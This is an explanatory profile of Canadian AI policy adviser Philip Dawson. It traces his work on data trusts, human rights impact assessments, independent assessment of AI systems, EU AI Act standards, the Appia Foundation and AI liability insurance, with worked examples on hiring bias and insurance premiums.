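# Philip Dawson on AI assurance, insurance and Canadian AI governance

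## Dawson's career and his early work on data trusts and human rights

Philip Dawson is a Canadian lawyer and policy adviser who works on the governance of artificial intelligence. He has worked for a company that built AI software, a university human rights centre and a firm that tests and insures AI systems, and has sat on several expert groups that write AI standards and guidelines. He often works on the question of how people outside a company can trust its AI without relying on the company's own claims. Over the years, his answer has shifted from law and public institutions toward the market. In an interview in the Responsible AI Institute's *Leaders in Responsible AI* (2024), he ranked incentives such as corporate purchasing rules among the main drivers of responsible AI, "much more than regulation". By then he worked for a company that sold AI assessments and warranties, so he had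 a commercial interest in this view.

Four terms from product regulation recur in his work. A *standard* is a document of agreed requirements or practices, approved by a recognised body. Following it is usually voluntary unless a law makes it binding. *Conformity assessment* means checking whether a product, system or organisation meets the requirements of a standard or a law. *Certification* is an independent body's formal statement that those requirements are met. In *third-party assurance*, a body independent of both maker and user evaluates an AI system, or how an organisation manages it, which gives others grounds to trust it.

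### Career

Dawson studied law, political science and comparative politics at McGill University and the London School of Economics, according to the World Economic Forum's biography, *Philip Dawson*. He has also held senior posts at a United Nations agency and in government, though MIT Sloan Management Review's profile, *Philip Dawson*, names neither employer.

Dawson became known as the public policy lead of Element AI, a Montreal company founded in October 2016 that sold AI software to businesses. In his slides *Responsible Innovation*, Dawson (2020) counted 450 "AI practitioners" at the company, with more than 100 doctorates among them. Its backers included Microsoft Ventures, Intel Capital, NVIDIA and Tencent, according to a company press release (Element AI, 2019). In 2020–2021 Dawson was also a Technology and Human Rights Fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School's Carr Center, where he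 studied how public-sector technology projects affect human rights. The fellowship led to his most substantial early publication, *Human rights impact assessments for AI* (Nonnecke and Dawson, 2022), which he wrote with Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley. It revised a paper that the two had first published in 2021.

After Element AI, Dawson worked as an independent consultant, which is how the OECD's *Philip Dawson* still describes him. He then joined Armilla AI, a Toronto firm that began by testing AI systems and now insures them. He was its Head of AI Policy for several years, and contributor pages such as Tech Policy Press' *Philip Dawson* still listed that title in 2026. In late November 2026, the staff list in Armilla AI's *About Armilla* listed him as Head of Distribution. In insurance, distribution means getting policies to customers, which Armilla does through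 brokers.

### Data trusts

Dawson's early work was about who controls the data that AI companies profit from. In December 2018, Element AI and Nesta, a British innovation foundation, brought lawyers, officials and technologists from six countries to a two-day workshop in Montreal. This led to the two organisations' white paper *Data Trusts*, published in March 2019. The paper names no individual authors, and the press release quotes Element AI's chief executive rather than Dawson, so its arguments belong to the two organisations. Dawson and his colleague Grace Abuhamad are credited with Element AI's companion chapter, *Towards data governance that empowers the public*, in APC's *Global Information Society Watch 2019*, a civil society report on AI and human rights.

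Both texts start from the failure of consent. People who sign up for an online service accept terms they cannot negotiate, often with no rival service available, and the company may not yet know all the ways it will use their data. Reading the terms is also impractical. Element AI and Nesta cited a 2008 estimate that an average person would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies of the websites they visit. Understanding about 30 per cent of the policies of Fortune 500 companies required a postgraduate education.

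Dawson and Abuhamad pointed out that plainer policies would not let people refuse when a company uses AI to infer sensitive facts they never supplied. People sometimes cannot refuse to supply the data either, as with Californians, who have to deal with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles if they want to drive. Digital Watch's *Equitable data governance that empowers the public* (2019) recorded that Dawson, moderating a session at the Internet Governance Forum in November 2019, mentioned that the department reportedly made $50 million a year from selling drivers' personal information.

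The American legal scholar Jack Balkin had proposed treating platforms as "information fiduciaries", which would owe their users loyalty as doctors and lawyers owe it to patients and clients. Dawson and Abuhamad doubted that this would change much, because companies already owe loyalty to their shareholders. They likened a platform in that position to a doctor who earns a commission on certain prescriptions, a comparison they borrowed from the law professor Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence.

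A data trust is a legal arrangement in which *trustees* manage data, or rights over data, for the benefit of named people or groups, called *beneficiaries*. A *settlor* places the data or rights in the trust under a charter that fixes the trust's purpose and terms. The trustees owe the beneficiaries loyalty, prudence and diligence, and must take legal action on their behalf. If the beneficiaries allege harm, the trustees must prove that they acted in the beneficiaries' best interests. Workshop participants thought that the duty of loyalty might also remove the need to offer trustees financial incentives, which would reintroduce a conflict of interest.

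Delacroix and Lawrence had developed a "bottom-up" version, in which the people whom the data describes are both settlors and beneficiaries. They pool their data rights in a trust whose aims they share, and a professional trustee bargains with companies on their behalf. The trust gains bargaining power with each new member because it could threaten to withdraw everyone's data at once. For this to work, trusts must be easy to set up and keep data secure, and trustees need the power to compel erasure and move data elsewhere. Delacroix and Lawrence wanted many such trusts, so that people could choose one that matched their views on privacy and switch to another.

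The white paper uses ride-sharing as an example. Riders and drivers put their rights over trip data into a trust, and the company negotiates with the trustee if it wants the data. The trustee might let city planners use aggregated trips to find where a new bus route is needed, and might open the records to a drivers' union looking for discrimination. It could also forbid the app to collect data from other apps on a driver's phone, or refuse to let drivers' data train self-driving cars unless the company paid. Some participants wanted the trust to earn money for its members. Others objected strongly because only people who could afford to turn down the money would keep their privacy.

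Element AI and Nesta relied on the state to get the company to negotiate with the trust. Cities already license taxis and ride-sharing firms, and could make dealing with the trust a condition of the licence. They conceded in the white paper that without enough members the model "may not take off". Most online platforms need no such licence, so the bottom-up trust is weakest against the companies that prompted the idea.

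Trustees who mishandled data would owe damages, and one proposal from the workshop was that they carry liability insurance, paid for from data licensing fees or by the state. This was at most a modest precursor to Dawson's later work on insurance. The white paper presented insurance as a way to ensure there was money to compensate people, and did not suggest that insurers would make trustees more careful.

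Dawson and Abuhamad acknowledged that it was uncertain whether property law or contract law would let people pool rights over their personal data. Some data also belongs, in a sense, to several people. A genetic record concerns relatives as well as the patient, and a trustee would have to decide what to do when only one of them wants it withdrawn. In the Element AI chapter, they suggested that Quebec law might avoid the ownership question, because under the province's Civil Code, trust property is not owned by the settlor, the trustee or the beneficiary. They cited no court that had applied the rule to personal data.

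Sean McDonald, who had taken part in the Montreal workshop and helped develop the idea of a "civic" trust with built-in public participation, raised a political objection. His essay "Reclaiming Data Trusts", which appeared days before the white paper and which the Global Solutions Initiative republished, warned that "large, well-financed interests trying to maximize data sharing" were shaping the debate. McDonald pointed out that a trust can be democratic, autocratic or plutocratic, and that trusts have long sheltered monopolies and dynastic wealth. He did not name Element AI, but an AI company with technology investors hosting the discussion of how the public's data should be shared is close to what he had in mind. The white paper also recommends using trusts "to increase access to data".

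The test case was in Toronto, where Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned to build a sensor-filled district on the waterfront. In 2018 it proposed a civic data trust to govern what the sensors collected. Companies would have to apply to the trustees and submit an impact assessment before installing equipment such as pedestrian counters. But Sidewalk Labs had drafted the privacy policy and data guidelines that the trust was to follow, and residents would "consent" by walking into the area. Participants in Montreal, who heard a presentation from the company's general counsel, felt "very strongly" that the plan would not change the imbalance of power. Dawson and Abuhamad also reported a more basic criticism, that the proposed trustee would not owe the fiduciary duties that make a trust worth having.

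Data trusts attracted policy interest for about a year. The OECD, the G20's digital ministers and the Canadian government all mentioned them in policy documents in May and June 2019. The Canadian proposal bears out some of McDonald's worry. Data trusts were meant to give people more say than consent did, but the proposal raised the possibility that companies could process de-identified information without consent if a data trust managed it. The Open Data Institute's three British pilots, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and municipal services, worked with organisations that already held data, so they did not test the bottom-up model either. The Toronto project collapsed. Dawson's next programme for AI governance, in his paper with Nonnecke, did not recommend data trusts.

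### Human rights and impact assessments

That paper is about impact assessments for AI systems and the decisions people make with them. An impact assessment is a structured review of the harm a system may do, and to whom, with measures to reduce it. Nonnecke and Dawson distinguish algorithmic impact assessments, which usually examine the system itself for problems such as biased training data or a model that nobody can explain, from human rights impact assessments. The latter begin with the people affected and identify which of their rights a product or business practice might damage, including in places and uses that the designers did not plan for. Nonnecke and Dawson wanted algorithmic assessments to draw on human rights assessments. Access Now, the digital rights group that commissioned the 2022 version, was sympathetic to this approach and had already campaigned for the European Union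 to regulate AI by rights rather than by risk.

The argument rests first on a comparison between human rights law and AI ethics. By 2021 there were at least 170 sets of AI principles. They shared words such as fairness and accountability but differed on what those words required, partly because their writers held different ethical theories. Human rights are backed by decades of treaties, charters and court decisions, so a developer told to avoid discrimination can look up what that has meant in, for example, employment. The law also makes some ethical ideals into legal duties. Administrative law generally entitles a person to reasons for an official decision and a chance to contest it, so a public body that relies on a system it cannot explain may already be breaking the law.

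This is persuasive for governments and less so for companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Nonnecke and Dawson rely on for their method, set out what firms ought to do but are not binding law. Their paper gives the example of Microsoft, which publishes an annual human rights report but has no obligation to disclose what it did about the problems it found. The meaning of discrimination may be more settled in law than in ethics, but Nonnecke and Dawson admit near the end that procedures for upholding human rights in AI are "equally muddled".

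Nonnecke and Dawson next warn that developers may understate the risk of their own systems. Most schemes reserve close scrutiny for "high-risk" uses, such as biometric identification or criminal sentencing. A developer that assigns its own risk level therefore has a reason to choose a low one, and a system wrongly labelled low-risk escapes the review that might have exposed the error. Nonnecke and Dawson document no company doing this, but the incentive is clear. The European Commission's 2021 draft of its AI Act left room for something similar, since providers of most high-risk systems could attest to their own compliance.

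Systems that do get a review may fare no better. The paper warns that assessments could become "smokescreens" for abuse. Facebook, for example, commissioned a human rights assessment of its part in the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar after the violence had happened. Mark Latonero and Aaina Agarwal found that the assessment missed the most serious harms of the company's AI-driven tools, and cautioned that one-off reviews after the event can turn into "ethics washing". Reviews can also be too narrow. A team that measures how often a facial recognition system misidentifies people may never ask whether fear of being misidentified keeps people away from protests. A review done before launch can also become outdated, because the system may behave differently a year later.

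Nonnecke and Dawson return to Sidewalk Toronto as a partial counterexample. Its human rights assessment consulted experts and local people and covered more than 50 proposed technologies before anyone had approved the project. They credit the assessment with strengthening the project's human rights safeguards. But nobody ever published the final report, and their source for the benefit is an affidavit from a lawsuit that the Canadian Civil Liberties Association brought against Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge. This is weak evidence by their own standard, which treats transparency as critical.

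They turned to Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making for a scheme with legal force. The federal government released the directive in 2019, and it took effect the following year. Before a department develops a system to make or support decisions about the public, its staff must fill in a questionnaire. The answers produce a raw impact score that reflects possible effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on the sustainability of ecosystems. The requirements increase with the level of impact and include outside peer review, public notice, human involvement in the decision and a "meaningful explanation" to the person concerned.

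On paper, the Directive's assessment answers several of Nonnecke and Dawson's complaints, because it comes early, is compulsory and ties the score to specific duties. However, they found that departments had completed and published few assessments by 2021, and that critics faulted the government for not enforcing the rule. They cite a February 2021 *Globe and Mail* report in which the privacy commissioner said that the defence department had skirted it. Nonnecke and Dawson generously attribute much of the trouble to the difficulty of finding money, expertise and institutional support for a new compliance task, a difficulty that large technology companies also know well. The Directive also lets the department that wants the system do the scoring, which is the same weakness they had identified in risk labels.

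Cost affects all of this. A full human rights assessment with fieldwork may suit a smart city but would overwhelm a small firm, so the paper favours "light touch" versions for smaller projects. It does not fully address the problem that short, cheap reviews are also the most likely to measure what is easy to measure and miss the rest.

Nonnecke and Dawson propose standards and certification as part of the remedy, and this section of the paper points most clearly toward Dawson's later work. Standards could define what a competent assessment contains, and independent assessors could then check it. But they warn that companies that certify themselves have a conflict of interest. Outside assessors are more rigorous but can be "extraordinarily costly", and few people are qualified to examine complex AI systems. An undeserved certificate may also produce "false trust", as deceptive organic labels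 have. They see some hope in software that would check compliance automatically and keep checking after launch.

Their seven recommendations follow from these concerns. Laws that require large platforms to assess their risks should cover international human rights and make the platforms disclose what they did in response. Standards for managing AI quality and risk should explicitly address the same rights. Independent assessment teams should include people with proven human rights expertise, and governments should help such experts and civil society groups take part in writing standards, including by subsidising their travel. They also call for a model method of assessment that traces how a technical fault harms a person, and for public research funding for tools that protect privacy, detect bias and monitor systems continuously.

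The remaining recommendation is the strongest. Where companies assess themselves, monitoring after release should be able to trigger an independent assessment, for instance when a company breaks its obligations in a way that raises human rights concerns. People affected by a system, or groups acting for them, should be able to report harm and prompt an official investigation. This would let outsiders challenge a false low-risk label, but it still depends on someone noticing the problem. The paper notes earlier that people who do not know an AI system was involved in a decision can hardly tell whether it violated their rights, so a complaints procedure is of little use to them until somebody else has examined the system.

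## Independent assessment of AI systems and the standards behind it

Nonnecke and Dawson wanted outside assessment mainly to protect the rights of people subject to AI systems. At Armilla, Dawson argued that customers should require an independent test of an AI system before they buy it. His reasons were that companies buy AI they have not tested, that a vendor's policies do not show how its product behaves, and that buyers influence vendors more than regulators do.

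### Testing as a condition of purchase

On MIT Sloan Management Review's expert panel on responsible AI, in 2024 or earlier, Dawson said that companies' responsible AI programmes helped them manage the risks of tools they had bought, but "often only after they have been integrated and deployed". He added that many companies did not assess products before buying them, because they lacked the money, the expertise or a policy requiring it. Most had not adapted how they vetted suppliers to AI. A company could therefore buy a generative AI product without measuring its bias, its vulnerability to attack or the legal liability it carried.

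Dawson cited no survey for these impressions, and his firm sold assessments to such companies. He also saw some progress, since companies had begun to include independent evaluations in their purchasing process. Later accounts describe much the same gap. *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* warned in 2026 that buyers have "no reliable, independent basis" for knowing whether a product will perform as promised. Resaro, a testing firm that also sells assurance, produced the paper with the non-profit Partnership on AI.

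Dawson also said that companies had put money into policies, procedures and training but not into testing. He told the panel that "a superficial approach to AI testing" was why a large proportion of AI projects failed in development or risked causing harm after release. He gave no figures for this, but the case for testing hardly depends on them, because a policy records only what an organisation intends to do, and someone has to observe the system to learn how it behaves. In *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, Dawson (2026) extended the criticism to benchmarks, which "rarely capture how a system behaves in operational conditions".

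The claim that buyers matter more than regulators is harder to defend. In his June 2024 interview with the Responsible AI Institute, Dawson said companies were adding independent assessments to their vendor requirements. He also mentioned an Armilla client in hiring technology that had been acquired, and said the press release from the company that bought it highlighted Armilla's assessment and warranty. This is evidence that a good assessment helps to sell a company, but not that it improved the product. Dawson had also told the MIT panel that responsible AI was first of all "a proactive response to emerging legal, governance, and technical standards". If so, some of the pressure buyers put on vendors through contracts comes from the law.

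Assurance providers give regulators a larger role. The DRCF, a forum where British regulators coordinate their work on digital services, found a "widespread view" among providers that regulators could help drive demand. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, published in March 2026, lists regulation, liability and market expectations as the sources of demand, and concludes that independent assurance remains underused. If purchasing rules were as powerful as Dawson suggested in 2024, demand should have been stronger by 2026.

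Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, summarised the report's explanation for Armilla. Many organisations underestimate what can go wrong with AI, and others do not know that independent assessors exist. Some are waiting for regulation to settle before they spend money. Developers worry about showing outsiders their models and documents, and they already have their own testing teams. Companies waiting for clearer rules count against Dawson's ranking, because regulation decides whether they buy an assessment. Dawson took part in the 2025 workshop that informed the report, so its support for assurance is not entirely independent of him.

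Some of the Partnership on AI's proposals would also use government purchasing to set rules for AI vendors. Governments would count independent assurance in a vendor's favour when buying AI, and eventually require it.

Stronger demand could still produce poor assessments. Lukasz Szpruch, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who is also affiliated with the Alan Turing Institute, raised this problem on a panel with Dawson in February 2026. According to Buckley's summary in *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (2026), Szpruch warned that without rigorous standards for auditing AI systems, assurance would probably become a box-ticking exercise in which assessors compete on price rather than quality. A purchasing rule could easily have this effect. If the customer asks only for an independent report, and the vendor chooses and pays the assessor, the vendor has a strong incentive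 to pick the cheapest and least intrusive one.

Dawson responded on the panel that assessors and insurers need common methods for evaluating AI systems. He said that standards for how organisations govern AI already existed, but competing initiatives had produced different ways of testing the systems themselves. A common method would help buyers recognise a superficial report, though it would not change who pays for the report. The Partnership on AI has proposed professional associations that vet their members, investigate complaints and expel assessors who break the rules. Assessors who broke the rules would then risk losing work, provided that buyers insisted on hiring members of such associations.

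### Certificates, benchmarks and deployed systems

A vendor who tells a customer that "independent experts have checked our AI" could mean several different things. Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants. The vendor holds a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and the language model inside the product scores well on a public test for bias. An employer runs 1,000 applications through the software, 400 of them from women, and interviews the 100 people it ranks highest. Only 20 are women, so the software has selected 5 per cent of the women and about 13 per cent of the men.

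The certificate could be sound. An auditor who checks a company against ISO/IEC 42001 examines how it manages AI, including its policies, division of responsibilities, and process for assessing and responding to risks. The auditor might discover that the vendor had no plan for detecting bias or had ignored complaints from applicants. But certification does not mean that a given system performs well. The vendor could have followed a sensible procedure, tested the software on an unrepresentative set of applications and missed the problem.

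A benchmark gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers. A suitable one would catch a model that rated the same CV lower under a woman's name. It would probably miss a fault that the vendor introduced later, in the rules that turn the model's output into a ranking. For example, those rules might mark people down for gaps in employment, which would count against women who had taken time off to raise children. The shortlist could then be biased even if the model treated male and female names identically.

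To assess the deployed system, an assessor would run the employer's version of the software on the employer's applicants and measure the gap between men and women in who gets an interview. The assessor could then remove the penalty for career breaks, rank the same people again and see whether the gap shrinks. This would not settle whether the employer had broken the law, since the men and women might differ in relevant qualifications. The result also might not hold after a software update or for a job that attracted different applicants.

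Dawson argues for this last kind of assessment, and the Partnership on AI agrees that assurance is "most critical at the systems level". It also depends most on the vendor's cooperation. An assessor can detect a biased shortlist by submitting applications, but may need the ranking rules and technical documents to explain it. The Partnership on AI found that assessors often struggle to get such access, and in 2024 the UK government identified limited information about new models as a constraint on assurance. Dawson's reliance on purchasing power is weakest for small employers, which probably cannot insist on access as a bank buying thousands of licences can. Follow-up is also rare. In the Partnership on AI's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust* (2026), Thalia Khan described monitoring after deployment as the service that customers request least.

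Even a willing vendor needs to know what result would be good enough. In *From Audit to Insurance*, Dawson (2026) interviewed Gemma Galdon-Clavell, founder of the auditing company Eticas, an Armilla partner. She complained that most standards are "too general", because they deal with how an organisation is run, or "too specific", because they measure technical details that do little for safety. She wanted standards to set acceptable ranges for a system's effects on people. For automated decisions, Eticas often uses proportionality, which means results should match the make-up of the affected population as closely as possible. By that measure, the employer's shortlist should have included about 40 women.

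Galdon-Clavell's criticism fits ISO/IEC 42001 well, though numerical limits are hard to choose. Proportionality is easy to check, but a hospital screening for a disease that is more common among older people should flag them more often. She also gave the example of language models used in education, where Eticas has suggested to clients that the rate of unidentified harm or drift should stay below 2 per cent. Measuring this rate means finding cases that the usual monitoring missed, presumably by having people review a sample of conversations, so the limit's reliability depends on the quality of that review.

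### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is an attempt to give such standards legal force. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk, use data of adequate quality and allow for human oversight, among other duties. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards, which the European Commission asks recognised standards bodies to write. A finished standard becomes a *harmonised standard* when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal duties it covers.

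Hiring software falls within these rules, since the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists tools that sort CVs among its high-risk examples. But a high-risk label does not necessarily bring in an outside assessor. The European Commission's *Article 43* page reproduces the Act's rules on conformity assessment as they stood before amendments in 2026:

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
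|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider, through "internal control" |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, where the standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | Whoever those rules require, with the AI requirements added |

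A *notified body* is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out conformity assessments. The provider of the biased hiring tool would not need one. It would check its own quality management and technical documents and declare that the system complied. Nonnecke and Dawson warned about this conflict of interest in 2021. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to these uses, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

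Dawson wants standards so that independent assessors have something to measure against. The EU's rules for biometrics also complicate this view, because a provider that fully applies harmonised standards can choose to do without an independent assessor. Wahl expected the Act's compulsory assessments to create "hard demand" for assurance, but for hiring software, lawyers and the provider's own staff could meet much of that demand.

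The standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They then adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called an "exceptional and temporary measure". If national members approve a draft at the consultation stage, the bodies can skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. This saves time but risks publishing a first edition with known problems.

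By late 2026 the Act had one harmonised standard, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it gained its legal status on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC introduced it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) with "This standard changes everything." The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers, including how they control and document a system's development. It is therefore another standard for the organisation, and the employer in the example would learn little from it about who gets an interview. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and other requirements were still in preparation.

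The delay has already led the European Union to amend the Act. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late standards and slow preparations for conformity assessment in the member states. The rules for hiring tools and the other listed uses, originally due in August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considered the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and the changes had only given the EU more time.

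The postponement helps Dawson's case because an employer that buys hiring software in December 2026 can already require testing in the contract, even though the Act's high-risk rules won't apply for another year. The postponement is not evidence that employers are adding such requirements.

### Canadian standards and the Appia Foundation

Dawson co-chaired the Data Governance Standardization Collaborative of the Standards Council of Canada, the federal body that oversees the country's standards system. The council has also run a pilot on assessing organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. Such a pilot can show whether auditors can apply the standard consistently, but like the standard, it focuses on management. Armilla's staff contributed to a separate certification working group at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute and supported AI Verify, Singapore's testing initiative.

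His most recent project is the Appia Foundation, a consortium that writes criteria for judging whether an AI system meets existing standards and laws. Its host, the Linux Foundation (2026), announced it on 17 June 2026 with 13 members. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Arm build models or the computing platforms that models run on. Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens use AI in their products and services. Nemko and Naaia work on testing and compliance, and Armilla was the only insurer.

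In his July account of the project, Dawson described two layers of specifications. The "Requirements and Guidance" layer covers what a system has to achieve, and the "Assessment Enablement" layer covers how an assessor should check whether it does. For hiring software, the requirements might include treating men and women fairly. The assessment criteria would then have to specify which applicants to test the software on, how to measure the difference between groups and perhaps how large a difference is acceptable. Galdon-Clavell found this middle ground missing, but Appia has yet to show that its members can agree on such details. They were still drafting the specifications when Appia launched.

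Dawson wants the criteria to be neutral and reusable. If each assessor uses a private method, a customer cannot compare two vendors, and a vendor may have to pay for a new test whenever a customer prefers a different assessor. With shared criteria, the vendor could show one set of evidence to its customers, regulators and insurers. Dawson argues people will trust that evidence more if no single company, government or industry controls the criteria. He does not expect one test to suit every sector and country. OpenAI gives a similar reason for joining in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, where it says third parties could produce "clearer and more reusable evidence" when different organisations supply the parts of a system.

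The Appia Foundation's own description is more modest in some respects. It says that meeting its specifications is "a technical result, not a legal status", so a company that meets them may still be breaking the law. It has not decided whether to run its own certification schemes. The specifications will be free to use, though some will refer to standards that other bodies publish on their own terms. Working groups open to all members write the specifications, and an advisory board is to bring in academics, governments and civil society groups.

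That arrangement prevents one company from controlling the criteria, but the criteria could still suit companies better than the people their systems affect. Most of the founding members make or use AI, and all of them would benefit from tests they can pass at a reasonable cost. No member represents job applicants whom the software has rejected. Nonnecke and Dawson had recommended paying for civil society groups to help write standards, which would give those groups more influence than a seat on an advisory board.

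Dawson's historical model is Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation founded in 1894 with support from fire insurers. Its tests gave buyers a simple sign that an electrical product met recognised safety expectations, so they did not have to examine the wiring themselves. He also cites FM Global, a property insurer that combined engineering advice, loss prevention and certification. In both cases, shared tests helped insurers understand a new kind of risk.

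Dawson acknowledges that AI is "more dynamic, contextual, and probabilistic" than electrical equipment. This difference is serious because a tested lamp works much the same in every house, whereas hiring software can change with an update and behave differently for each employer. The incentives also differ. Fire insurers paid when buildings burned down, so they had good reason to support strict tests. Appia includes one small insurance firm alongside much larger companies whose products the criteria would cover.

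The difference between a lamp and a hiring tool also limits how far one company can rely on another's evidence. Under what Appia calls "evidence pass-through", a company that builds on someone else's model can use the model maker's evidence instead of repeating the tests. This would avoid a great deal of duplicated work on matters such as security. But in Galdon-Clavell's experience as an auditor, model-level safeguards erode as companies adapt a model and combine it with other systems. In the hiring example, even if the model maker and the software vendor each supplied valid evidence about their own product, the employer would still have to test the combination on its own applicants. Appia leaves each party accountable for its own use of a system, so this testing falls to the employer as the buyer, and by Dawson's account buyers often did no testing at all.

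## Insurance as a way to govern AI risk

In his later work, Dawson looks to insurers to make companies test their AI, because an insurer has to pay when a system it covers causes a loss. *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* (Dawson and Wahl, 2026) describes how this could work. Ordinary business policies exclude AI losses or leave it unclear whether they are covered, so companies need separate insurance. An insurer can learn enough about a system to *underwrite* it (decide whether to cover the risk, at what price and on what conditions). Companies then improve their systems to get cover or pay less for it, which makes AI safer even while lawmakers are still working out the rules.

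Dawson and Wahl were responding to a paper by Miranda Bogen and Tina Park of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. According to Dawson and Wahl, Bogen and Park think private insurance can be an alternative way to govern AI. But Bogen and Park also make two observations that complicate Dawson's argument: actuaries have little data on past AI losses, and the largest AI developers may be able to insure themselves.

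### From testing to insurance

Armilla started in 2021 with a software platform for evaluating AI models. In September 2023 it added a warranty, an insurer-backed promise to pay if an AI product falls short of its stated performance. According to Armilla AI's *Armilla Launches Armilla Guaranteed™* (2023), Armilla first assessed the product in "just a few hours". If the product later missed its targets, the buyer got the licence fee back. One early client, BUDDI AI, sold hospitals software that assigns billing codes to patients' charts. The warranty backed BUDDI AI's guarantee to code over 70 per cent of charts each month at 95 per cent accuracy.

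A warranty of this kind protects the buyer but not the people the product harms. If hiring software missed an agreed target, the employer would recover its licence fee, but that refund would probably cover little of the cost if rejected applicants then sued for discrimination. Liability insurance pays for the policyholder's legal defence and the compensation it owes to others.

Armilla launched liability cover with the insurer Chaucer on 22 April 2025. The policy covered claims over hallucinations (false or misleading output), model drift (performance that worsens over time) and other departures from expected behaviour (Chaucer, 2025). Armilla developed it from the warranty because customers wanted broader protection, according to Insurance Journal (2025). By January 2026, Armilla was offering up to $25 million of cover per organisation (Armilla AI, 2026). It had extended the cover to mistakes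 by AI agents, damage to other people's property, data leaks without a security breach, and fines under AI laws where insuring them is legal.

A month later the two firms combined Armilla's policy with Chaucer's cyber insurance. According to Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026), the cyber policy covers a ransomware attack, and the AI policy covers a chatbot's false advice. Rules agreed in advance divide losses that involve both.

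Armilla is a *managing general agent*, a firm that insurers authorise to choose customers, set terms and issue policies on their behalf. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, calls such an agent a *coverholder*, and Armilla became one in 2024. The insurers, not Armilla, pay the claims, and they may pass some of the cost to reinsurers, which insure insurers. This weakens Dawson's comparison with the fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories, who bore the losses themselves. Armilla would suffer if heavy claims drove its insurers away, but such agents usually earn commission on the policies they sell, which gives them a reason to sell more.

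### Gaps in ordinary policies

Most business policies date from before generative AI and do not mention it. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that lawyers call such cover "silent AI" because the insurer has neither promised nor refused to pay for AI losses. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

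Some insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their coverage. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies. These policies cover injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. The broadest exclusion removes coverage for all of these when they arise out of generative AI. If an engineer uses a chatbot while designing a machine that later injures someone, the insurer and the manufacturer could easily disagree about whether the injury counts as "arising out of" generative AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed still broader wording, which would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

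CSIS, a Washington think tank, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests for AI exclusions by April 2026. Approval allows insurers to use the exclusions but doesn't require them to, and AIG said it had no current plans to use those it had approval for. In April, the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff told EconoFact (2026) that most insurers had not excluded AI from their policies and had seen few AI claims. In July, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes said in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) that filings were increasing but that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use the exclusions. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force.

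CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of corporate insurance policy. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations "Excluded". This probably exaggerates the gap in cover, because a company needs only one policy to cover a given risk. Dawson is right that cover is uncertain, but companies may already be insured against some AI risks. Employment practices insurance, for example, still covers discrimination claims over AI hiring tools.

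### How a premium can reward safety

An insurer would have to know the size and probability of a firm's possible loss, as an invented example shows. Two firms each face a possible loss of $2 million. The yearly probability is 4 per cent for the riskier firm and 1 per cent for the safer one, so their expected losses are $80,000 and $20,000 a year. An insurer that charges 1.5 times the expected loss, to cover its costs and leave a margin, would charge them $120,000 and $30,000. If a safeguard costing $70,000 a year reduces the riskier firm's probability to 1 per cent, the firm saves $90,000 a year in premiums, which is $20,000 more than the safeguard costs.

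Now suppose the insurer has equal numbers of both kinds of firm and cannot tell them apart. It charges everyone $75,000, so adopting the safeguard doesn't lower a firm's premium. Each safer firm pays $45,000 too much for its risk and may drop its cover. If enough of them do, the insurer has to raise the price for the remaining firms. Economists call this *adverse selection*.

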